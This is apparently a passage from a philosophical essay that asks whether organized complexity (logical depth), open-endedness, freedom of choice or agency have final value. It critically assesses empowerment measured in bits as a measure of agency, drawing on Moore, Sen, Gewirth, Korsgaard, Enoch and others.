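In *Universal Ethics*, Vidal and Delahaye propose that organized complexity has intrinsic value. They want an ethics that any intelligent being could adopt, including a machine or an extraterrestrial, and that could give value to a symphony or a species as well as to people. They measure organized complexity by logical depth, which the physicist Charles Bennett introduced in 1988.

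They explicitly reject the idea that more bits mean more value. The standard measure of an object's information content is its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the object. By that measure random strings score highest, although randomness is the opposite of organization. Logical depth is instead the time that the shortest program takes to *run*:

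| A million digits | Shortest program | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Very short | Short |
| Coin tosses written as 0s and 1s | About as long as the string | Short |
| The digits of π | Very short | Longer |

The zeros and the coin tosses are both shallow, because the zeros are so simple and the program only has to copy out the tosses. So this measure, unlike information gain, gives very little value to a record of coin tosses.

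Bennett proved that deep objects can't arise quickly from shallow ones, so an object's depth is evidence of a long history and indicates how hard the object would be to rebuild. Vidal and Delahaye derive three duties from this: to preserve organized complexity, to increase it, and to support whatever preserves or increases it, such as libraries. The theory explains several common beliefs. Burning the last copy of a book is worse than burning one of a hundred, because two copies together are barely deeper than one. Endangered animals deserve more protection than common ones for the same reason. Killing a person destroys a structure that took a very long time to form.

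One objection is that nobody can compute logical depth. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that produces an object, we would have to know what every shorter program does, including whether it ever stops, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine whether a program stops. Vidal and Delahaye reply that scientists use approximations of Kolmogorov complexity, which isn't computable either. Zenil (2018), in *A Review and Introduction to New Aspects of Digital and Computational Approaches*, points out that depth is even harder to approximate. Any program that produces an object sets an upper limit on the object's Kolmogorov complexity but not on its depth, because a shorter program might be faster or slower.

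This makes depth a poor guide to action, but depth may still be what makes things valuable. Happiness, similarly, may be good even though nobody can measure it exactly.

The more serious objection is that a long computation can be worthless. Vidal and Delahaye cite the record of Bitcoin transactions as an example of great depth. Computers add to that record by making enormous numbers of guesses until one passes a test. Zenil uses the same example against them, since the guessing consumes a lot of electricity and increases the depth of the world without any evident benefit. A purer example would be a short program that scrambles a number over and over, printing only every trillionth result until it has printed a million. If there is no quicker way to get those results, the printout is very deep, but it isn't worth keeping for its own sake.

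Vidal and Delahaye might answer that the electricity could have supported something deeper, such as a forest. That may be true, but it only explains why the printout isn't worth the electricity. If the electricity were free and had no other use, the printout would still count as a treasure under the theory.

### New and learnable cruelties

In an imaginary prison, the warder invents a new torment every week. The later torments are harder and harder to foresee, but anyone who has studied the earlier ones can see how the new ones build on them. The series is open-ended by Hughes and colleagues' definition. It could also lead to general knowledge about pain, and after years of refinement the warder's instruments might have considerable logical depth. In a second prison, the warder inflicts the same torment every week, and the prisoners suffer exactly as much as those in the first.

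If open-endedness is good whatever it produces, the first prison is better than the second in at least one respect. This seems wrong, and most people would say that the warder's inventiveness makes the first prison no better, and perhaps worse. Hughes and colleagues can accept that judgement because they offer a definition, not a theory of value, but it is a serious problem for anyone who claims that endless novelty is always good in itself.

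Moore's ethics may explain this. He held that loving something evil for its own sake is a further evil, so a guard who enjoys the torments makes the prison worse. By his principle of organic unities, inventiveness can also make an orchestra better and a torture chamber worse. Inventiveness would then have final value only as part of some wholes.

Knowledge does better in this test. A historian who comes to understand how the prison worked seems to have gained something worth having, even if the knowledge comes too late to help anyone. Moore thought that hating evil for its own sake is good, and people can't hate a particular evil without knowing something about it. But this doesn't justify running the prison to get the knowledge, since something can have final value and still not be worth the harm done to get it.

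Vidal and Delahaye would object that torture damages human beings, who are far deeper than any instrument. That is true of most torture, but the warder might devise torments that hurt terribly without lasting damage. Vidal and Delahaye value happiness for its contribution to complexity, for example because stress makes animals less fit to reproduce. Their theory gives little reason to object to a pain that does no such harm and belongs to an increasingly elaborate practice. Zenil similarly complains that logical depth gives little guidance on whether to torture an animal.

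### One good among several

Moore was a pluralist. He thought several different things have final value, and he saw no reason to expect a single good just because it would make ethics tidier. A pluralist can keep much of what is attractive in these proposals. Understanding something important makes a life better, a new kind of good thing may add more than another copy of an old one, and an ancient language may be worth saving partly because nobody could make it again. So a goal can be good partly because of the understanding it would bring, and information gain about a well-chosen question may be a rough sign of how much understanding to expect.

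Henry Sidgwick objected that pluralism, the view that several things are good in themselves, provides no definite way to weigh one good against another. A pluralist who has time either to pursue a scientific insight or to cure a patient must still decide how much the insight is worth compared with the cure.

Anyone who says a single measure captures everything good avoids the weighing but has to accept whatever the measure implies. Vidal and Delahaye accept that we should prefer totalitarian societies if they turned out to be better at preserving and creating organized complexity, though they think democracies do better. They also admit that a strict application of their theory would at first sight value a genius above an average person. They avoid this by appealing to equal rights, which they expect to be best for democracy and social efficiency, so people's equality depends on its good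 effects. Someone who thinks open-endedness is the only good would be in a worse position, because they would have to say that the inventive warder's prison is better than the settled world, where everybody is happy and nobody makes anything new.

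## Whether agency is good in itself

Defenders of control can reply to the instrumentalist as defenders of knowledge do, by saying that part of what the measure tracks is good in itself. For control, that part is agency, the capacity to act for purposes or reasons. Some philosophers say that having options and choosing among them is good even when it changes nothing else. Others argue that anyone who acts is already committed to valuing their own agency, so no agent can coherently deny its value.

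### Saying no nine times

Suppose Anna and Ben both become bakers and enjoy it equally. Anna chose baking from ten trades, while baking was the only trade open to Ben in his village. Kreps's and Carter's explanations of why people want options don't show that the other nine trades benefited Anna, because baking was the best trade for her and she never needed the others. If her life is still better than Ben's in some respect, options have final value.

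Hurka argued in *Why Value Autonomy?* (1987) that a life like Anna's is better. He treats agency as an ideal of affecting the world and determining facts about it. Ben and Anna both make it true that they are bakers, but Anna also makes it true that she isn't a weaver, a sailor or anything else she could have been. Someone with ten options can, in Hurka's words, "say no nine times" and is responsible for those refusals.

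Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, describes a case that supports Hurka's view. Someone thinks they have several options, deliberates, and picks the one they consider best, which by luck was the only one available. When they find out, they judge that their choice lacked something. Many people would agree, and the usefulness of having options can't explain why, because the person would have chosen the same thing with real alternatives.

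Empowerment fits Hurka's view well. If each trade is a distinguishable outcome that Anna can bring about with certainty, her ten trades give her an empowerment of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, while Ben's single trade gives him log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

### Counting options

There is even a theorem that seems to favour this way of measuring freedom. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, considered how to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer. They assumed that the ranking is consistent and meets three conditions:

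- Any two sets with only one option offer the same freedom, namely none.
- Two different options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they compare.

They proved that only one ranking meets these conditions, and it simply counts the options.

To see why, suppose a person may be allowed into various rooms. Being confined to one room offers as much freedom as being confined to any other, and adding the same room to both options doesn't change how they compare. The kitchen offers as much freedom as the attic, so kitchen and cellar together offer as much as attic and cellar. The cellar offers as much as the garden, so attic and cellar offer as much as attic and garden. Kitchen and cellar therefore offer as much as attic and garden, and the same method works for any two pairs. Three rooms offer more freedom than two because kitchen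 and attic offer more than the kitchen alone, and adding the cellar to both doesn't change that.

In a deterministic world where each option leads to a distinguishable outcome, empowerment also depends only on the number of options and rises with it, so it ranks situations exactly as Pattanaik and Xu's rule does. Anyone who accepts the three conditions and wants to measure freedom therefore has to accept empowerment's ranking of these situations.

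But the theorem ranks amounts of freedom, and the claim that more freedom is better needs another premise. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting options "naive", so their result could also be a reason to doubt the conditions. The third condition is doubtful when options resemble each other. A person who can travel only by train has no choice, and neither does a person who can travel only in a blue car. If we offer each of them a red car as well, the third condition implies that they still have equal freedom, even though the first gains a real alternative and the second gains only a choice of colour.

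### Options that no one should take

The economist Amartya Sen objected that counting options ignores how good they are. If we only count, a choice among three dreadful options offers as much freedom as a choice among three excellent ones. He also gave the example of someone who can already have a good car and is then offered a similar one with a defective gearbox. She could reasonably say that her opportunities haven't grown.

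Sen even doubted that all situations without a choice are equally unfree. He gave the example of a person who would choose to read Shakespeare's *Cymbeline* on Sunday. He thought it absurd to call her equally unfree whether she is ordered to read that play or a matinee idol's memoirs, although her empowerment is 0 bits in both cases.

Gustafsson (2020) answers in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* that neither order leaves her any choice, so the two orders can't differ in freedom *of choice*. He thinks Sen has a wider freedom in mind, the freedom to lead the life one would choose. That seems a fair reading. But if this wider freedom is what matters, measuring it requires knowing what the person would choose, and empowerment was supposed to be measurable without that information.

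Gustafsson goes on to argue that freedom of choice has no final value at all. Suppose a person might be able to buy insurance, go without it, or get it free. Rational people can disagree about whether to buy it or go without, but everyone should prefer getting it free. He thinks that if freedom of choice has final value, all of the following must hold:

- Being able to buy or go without is better freedom of choice than having to buy, because a rational person could prefer either.
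- Adding "buy" and "go without" to "get it free" is no improvement, because no rational person would take them.
- Adding options never makes freedom of choice worse.
- Having to buy is no worse, as freedom of choice, than having to take the free insurance, because neither involves any choice.
- If one set of options is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third.

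These conditions contradict each other. By the second and third, having only the free insurance gives exactly as much freedom of choice as having all three options. Having all three gives at least as much as being able to buy insurance or go without, and being able to buy or go without gives more than having to buy. So having only the free insurance gives more freedom of choice than having to buy, which contradicts the fourth condition.

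Hurka would reject the second condition, since a person with all three options can turn down two of them. Empowerment also conflicts with that condition, because the two extra options raise the score from 0 to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Gustafsson replies with an employee whose boss tells her that she may have a lower salary whenever she likes. Nobody pressures her to accept, and she ignores the offer. If the offer includes seven lower salaries, her options rise from one to eight and her empowerment rises by 3 bits, but it is hard to see what is good about having the extra options.

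He also gives a more general argument for the second condition, in which the inferior options are added in two stages. First, the person gets two more free policies that differ from the original only in ways that nobody has reason to care about, such as the typeface. This doesn't improve their freedom in any way that matters. Then both new policies are made worse, until one is the policy they have to buy and the other is no policy at all. Making options worse can't improve their freedom either, so adding the two inferior options didn't improve it.

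This is a strong objection to counting, but a defender of freedom can give up the third condition instead. Perhaps making significant choices is what matters, and free insurance removes the dilemma that made this choice significant. Gustafsson answers that the free insurance might be only slightly better than the person's favourite of the other two options. If significant choices matter, losing this one should then outweigh the small gain, and the person would be worse off for having received a better offer. This result is odd but not absurd, since some climbers would regret a new cable car even if it gave them a slightly better view. But anyone who values significant choices needs a way to tell which choices are significant, and counting the options doesn't provide one.

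### Autonomy in pursuit of the good

The philosopher Joseph Raz used "autonomy" to mean being partly the author of one's own life. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he wrote that it is "valuable only if exercised in pursuit of the good."

Raz describes a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food and water to keep him alive. He can decide when to eat and when to sleep, but he has no choices that matter, so he can't lead an autonomous life. Suppose he also has ten numbered coins in his pocket. He can lay them out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of heads and tails, which gives him at least 10 bits of empowerment but makes almost no difference to his predicament.

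Wall accepts much of Raz's view, but thinks bad options can sometimes contribute to a person's autonomy. One of his cases comes from Bernard Williams's semi-fictional account of the painter Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Polynesia. Leaving them may be wrong, but the chance to go could still be important to living on his own terms. Painting is a worthwhile aim even if he pursues it in a bad way. Wall also thinks turning down a worthless option can make a person more autonomous, as Hurka's view implies. But he thinks someone who already has many good options generally gains nothing from additional worthless ones.

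In another of Wall's cases, a man has built his life around his family's farm, and the market drives it out of business. Suppose ten new jobs become available to him at the same time. He now has more options, but he can no longer lead the life he chose. Wall calls the farm a vital option for this man because he needs it to live on his own terms. Other people might not miss it. So we can't tell how much autonomy a set of options gives someone without knowing what they have already committed themselves to.

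Hurka may still be right about Anna. All ten of her trades may have been worth following, and her life may well be slightly better than Ben's because she chose among them. But Raz would explain this by the worth of the trades, and would give the salaries and the coin patterns no value.

### Gewirth's argument from acting to rights

Alan Gewirth, whose argument from agency came up earlier, didn't rely on intuitions about cases like Anna's. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he tried to show that anyone who acts must, on pain of contradicting themselves, accept that all agents have certain rights. The main steps, in the first person, are:

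1. I act for a purpose that I have freely chosen.
2. So I regard my purpose as good, at least in the sense that I think it worth pursuing.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I must hold that I have a right to them, which means that others ought not to interfere with them.
6. I have this right because I am an agent, so every agent has it.

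Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, translated this argument into formal logic and checked it with Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs. The program confirmed that the conclusion follows from their premises, and another program found that the premises are consistent with each other. But this doesn't show that the premises are true, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say that they aren't trying to defend Gewirth's theory. To make the argument valid, they had to add premises that he hadn't stated:

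- If I must regard something as good, and it is possible, then it ought to be so.
- If something ought to be so, then it ought to be possible for it to be so.
- Someone is interfering with a thing exactly when that thing isn't possible in the circumstances.

The last premise may just be a simplification. Taken literally, it means that if a man falls into a pit by accident and can't have well-being as a result, somebody must be interfering with him.

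The first added premise matters much more because it is a bridge premise, taking the argument from "I need this" to "this ought to be so". Fuenmayor and Benzmüller explain this "ought" as an instrumental obligation, and the premise is plausible if it means only that I ought to protect my freedom for my own purposes. But the proof then uses the same "ought" to conclude that *other people* ought not to interfere. A chess player who wants to win ought to protect her king, but it doesn't follow that her opponent ought to leave it alone.

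Gewirth answers that I can't consistently say both "I must have freedom" and "it is all right for others to take my freedom away". But suppose two shipwrecked sailors reach a plank that will hold only one. Each must have the plank to survive, and each can see that the other has no duty to let go. Williams made a similar objection to Gewirth in 1985, arguing that an agent can want others not to interfere, and resist them when they do, without thinking they are obliged to stop.

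Critics also attack the step from my rights to everyone's. Suppose step 5 shows only that I must claim a right from my own point of view, because I need what it protects. By the same reasoning, you must claim a right from yours. I can accept that you have as much reason to make your claim as I have to make mine, and still see no reason to comply with it. In the computer's proof, the step to everyone is simple logic because the proof concerns an arbitrary agent, but this works only because the "ought" in step 5 already applies to everybody. So step 6 raises no further problem if we accept Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's first added premise, and the argument fails before step 6 if we reject it.

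### Korsgaard's regress and Katsafanas's will to power

Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Kant, looks for the commitment in how people justify their choices. Her argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) is roughly this. A woman buys a piano because she wants to play. We can ask why her wanting to play is a reason to do anything. If she mentions a further desire, we can ask the same about that. The questions end only when she reaches something whose value doesn't depend on anything else, and Korsgaard thinks this must be her own humanity, meaning her capacity to set goals and act on reasons. By treating her desires as reasons, she has been treating herself as someone who matters.

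However, questions about why something is worth doing may end before they reach agency. If someone takes a painkiller for toothache, the way toothache feels seems to be reason enough. Korsgaard also needs to show that whatever gives things value must itself be valuable. This isn't true of every property, since a monarch can make people knights without being a knight.

Kantians also disagree about which capacity has this special value. *The Value of Freedom* argues that only the capacity for moral autonomy has unlimited value, and criticises Kantians who understand autonomy as a capacity to set ends. If that is right, an agent could be very good at choosing and reaching goals and still lack the capacity Kant thought so valuable.

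In *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics* (2013), Paul Katsafanas starts from Nietzsche and argues that people who pursue a goal also aim to meet resistance and overcome it. Nietzsche called this aim the will to power. Since an aim sets a standard of success for whoever has it, people have some reason to prefer goals that challenge them.

This could explain why the children invited to play a game tended to jump for pencils when easier ones were within reach. It fits less well with people taking the lift instead of the stairs, though Katsafanas can say that they have other aims, which sometimes outweigh this one. He bases his argument on how human drives work, so it wouldn't necessarily apply to agents without them.

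The will to power differs from a desire for empowerment. Someone who can bring about any of 1,024 outcomes by pressing a button has 10 bits of empowerment but meets no resistance. A climber halfway up a difficult route may have only two places to put her foot, but by Katsafanas's standard she is doing better, because she has resistance to overcome.

### Why be an agent?

Korsgaard and Katsafanas are both constitutivists, meaning they derive norms from what being an agent involves. David Enoch raised a general objection to this approach in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Suppose that being an agent requires having a certain aim. Someone without that aim can reply that they are happy to be a "shmagent", who behaves much like an agent but lacks the aim, and ask why it is better to be an agent.

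Enoch compares this with chess. Someone who doesn't try to checkmate their opponent may not really be playing chess, but that gives them no reason to try unless they have a reason to play.

The usual reply is that people can choose whether to play chess but not whether to be agents. Luca Ferrero (2009) argued that agency is inescapable because even asking for a reason to be an agent is an exercise of agency, whereas we can ask whether to play chess while doing something else. On this view, the shmagent's question either makes no sense or comes from someone who is already an agent and so has the aim.

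Enoch replied in 2011 that we may have no reason to do an activity well even if we can't escape it. If guards force a prisoner to play chess every day, he can't avoid playing, but he may still wonder why he should care about winning. The example isn't quite fair, since the prisoner can think about chess without playing it. But Enoch's reply is reasonable, because Ferrero shows only that people can't question the value of agency without exercising it, not that agency is good.

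Even a complete answer to Enoch would do little to support the case for empowerment, because its defenders would still have to show that gaining control is the aim every agent must have. A monk who gives away his possessions and vows to obey his abbot acts for a reason, yet he gives up a great deal of control. If a theory implies that he isn't an agent, he can reasonably ask what is wrong with being a shmagent.

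### The norms of living things

Another way to find norms that nobody imposed is to look at life. Heylighen contrasts a river, which does nothing to replenish itself in a drought, with a thirsty animal, which may travel a long way to find water. He explains the difference by autopoiesis, or self-production. An organism continually rebuilds its own parts, and dies if this process stops. What helps the process is good for the organism and what threatens it is bad, and Heylighen calls this distinction the origin of value.

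*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* describes normativity in much the same way. Because a living system must keep itself going, its actions can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from its own organisation. The paper distinguishes whether an artificial agent can evaluate its own behaviour from whether the standard it uses is its own. A robot might constantly check how much empowerment it has gained and still be using a standard its designer chose.

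This is a reasonable account of how creatures arose for which things can go well or badly. But a system's own standard need not be a good one. A tapeworm has norms in this sense, and it meets them by living in someone's gut. Killing the tapeworm is bad for it, but hardly anyone thinks this counts against treating the patient.

People can also reject the standard that their bodies set. A hunger striker knows that eating would keep her alive, but she refuses food to protest against an injustice. Her body's need is one consideration among several, and she may be right that it isn't decisive.

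Self-maintenance isn't a reason to maximise control anyway. Heylighen cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who held that achieving a goal in the real world means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits. A person's temperature, for example, should stay close to 37°C rather than be as high as possible. To maintain itself, an organism needs enough control to stay within such limits, and more would help only as a precaution.

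### Does empowerment measure agency?

Even if one of these arguments showed that agency is good in itself, empowerment would still be an unreliable measure of it. The thermostat had some empowerment but no agency, and even among agents, empowerment is a poor guide to how much agency each has.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* mentions addicted smokers, who may be autonomous in general but unable to control this one activity. Suppose a more serious addiction controls nearly everything a man does. He is rich and lives in a large city, where he could bring about 1,024 outcomes this evening, so he has 10 bits of empowerment. Every evening he takes the drug, although he wishes he didn't. A woman in a remote village could bring about only four outcomes this evening, which is 2 bits, and she chooses among them as she thinks best. He has five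 times her empowerment, but she is more autonomous.

Empowerment depends on what the addict could do, not on what he does, as with the visitor who stood silently by the door. A defender might say that we shouldn't count the other 1,023 things because the addict can't really do them. That may be true, but nothing outside him prevents him from doing them, so to exclude them we need a theory of which actions are within a person's control. Such a theory is a large part of a theory of agency.

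The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* compares people who fail to govern themselves with political leaders who fail to govern their territory. A leader's authority doesn't guarantee control of events. Similarly, a person can act without being moved by their own power to decide.

An obvious repair is to measure how much information the agent's *actual* choices carry into what happens. Unpredictable behavior scores higher on this measure, but being unpredictable isn't the same as being in charge of one's life. The addict does the same thing every evening, so he scores 0, which seems right. But a son who visits his sick mother every evening, because he has thought about it and decided that he should, also scores 0. If he threw dice each evening to pick one of four activities with equal probability, he would score 2 bits.

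We might do better by measuring how an agent responds to reasons. *Autonomy and Orthonomy* argues that autonomy depends on responsiveness to reasons, and observes that the value of self-government is hard to see if it is equally compatible with good and bad actions. Suppose a child is equally likely to be hungry, cold, tired or frightened, and an attentive father responds with food, a blanket, a bed or a hug, as needed. Each need leads to a different action, so his actions carry log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information about the child's needs. If he always did the same thing, his actions would carry 0 bits.

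A cruel father can also score 2 bits. He brings food when the child is cold, a blanket when the child is hungry, and so on, always choosing something that won't help. His actions depend on the child's needs just as reliably as the attentive father's do. To tell the two apart, we have to say which action each situation calls for. A measure of responsiveness to reasons therefore needs a list of reasons, which makes it depend on a view about what an agent should do.

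Empowerment also doesn't measure what other people are doing to the agent. Wall imagines a manipulator who controls how someone with excellent powers of reflection uses those powers. This person isn't living on their own terms, but they may have as many outcomes within reach as before, and therefore the same empowerment.

Threats raise a related problem. A stranger who says your car will probably be damaged if you park in a certain spot may be threatening you or warning you about the building work overhead. Your options are the same in both cases. Wall thinks an unjust threat is somewhat worse for your autonomy than a warning, though only slightly when it comes from a stranger. It would matter much more coming from your employer or spouse, because it would affect a relationship that is important to your life.

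Finally, giving up options can be a way of exercising agency. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. The ropes left him able to bring about very little, but they kept him to his own decision when having more options would have led him to abandon it. Wall says that people who marry also limit their future options, and that making binding commitments is an important way to live on one's own terms.

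### What the measure would gain

Suppose that, despite these difficulties, agency is good in itself. The bridge premise would then be that a goal is good, at least in one respect, because it protects or increases someone's agency. An empowerment gain could be evidence that a goal does this, but it wouldn't make the goal good.

A rise in empowerment would sometimes be good evidence that someone has gained options worth having. If the man in the pit gets a ladder, he can return to his family, look for work or travel, and his empowerment rises along with his control over his own life. The gain in bits is informative because we already know that he is a person, that he can govern himself, and that the new options are worth having. If we had only the number, we couldn't tell whether he had gained a ladder or a few more coins.

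The evidence is weaker for someone who already has plenty of options. Gewirth's argument, if it worked, would protect only the freedom and well-being that people need in order to act. That might well include going from 1 possible outcome to 4. Going from 1,024 to 4,096 is an equal gain in bits, but it is hard to believe that anyone needs it to act.

Gewirth's argument would also give a reason to care about other people's agency, which empowerment does not. It would count against stealing the only key to the yard, however many bits of empowerment the thief gained. It might also support one of the requirements that Heitzig and Potham stipulate, that it makes no difference which person has the power.
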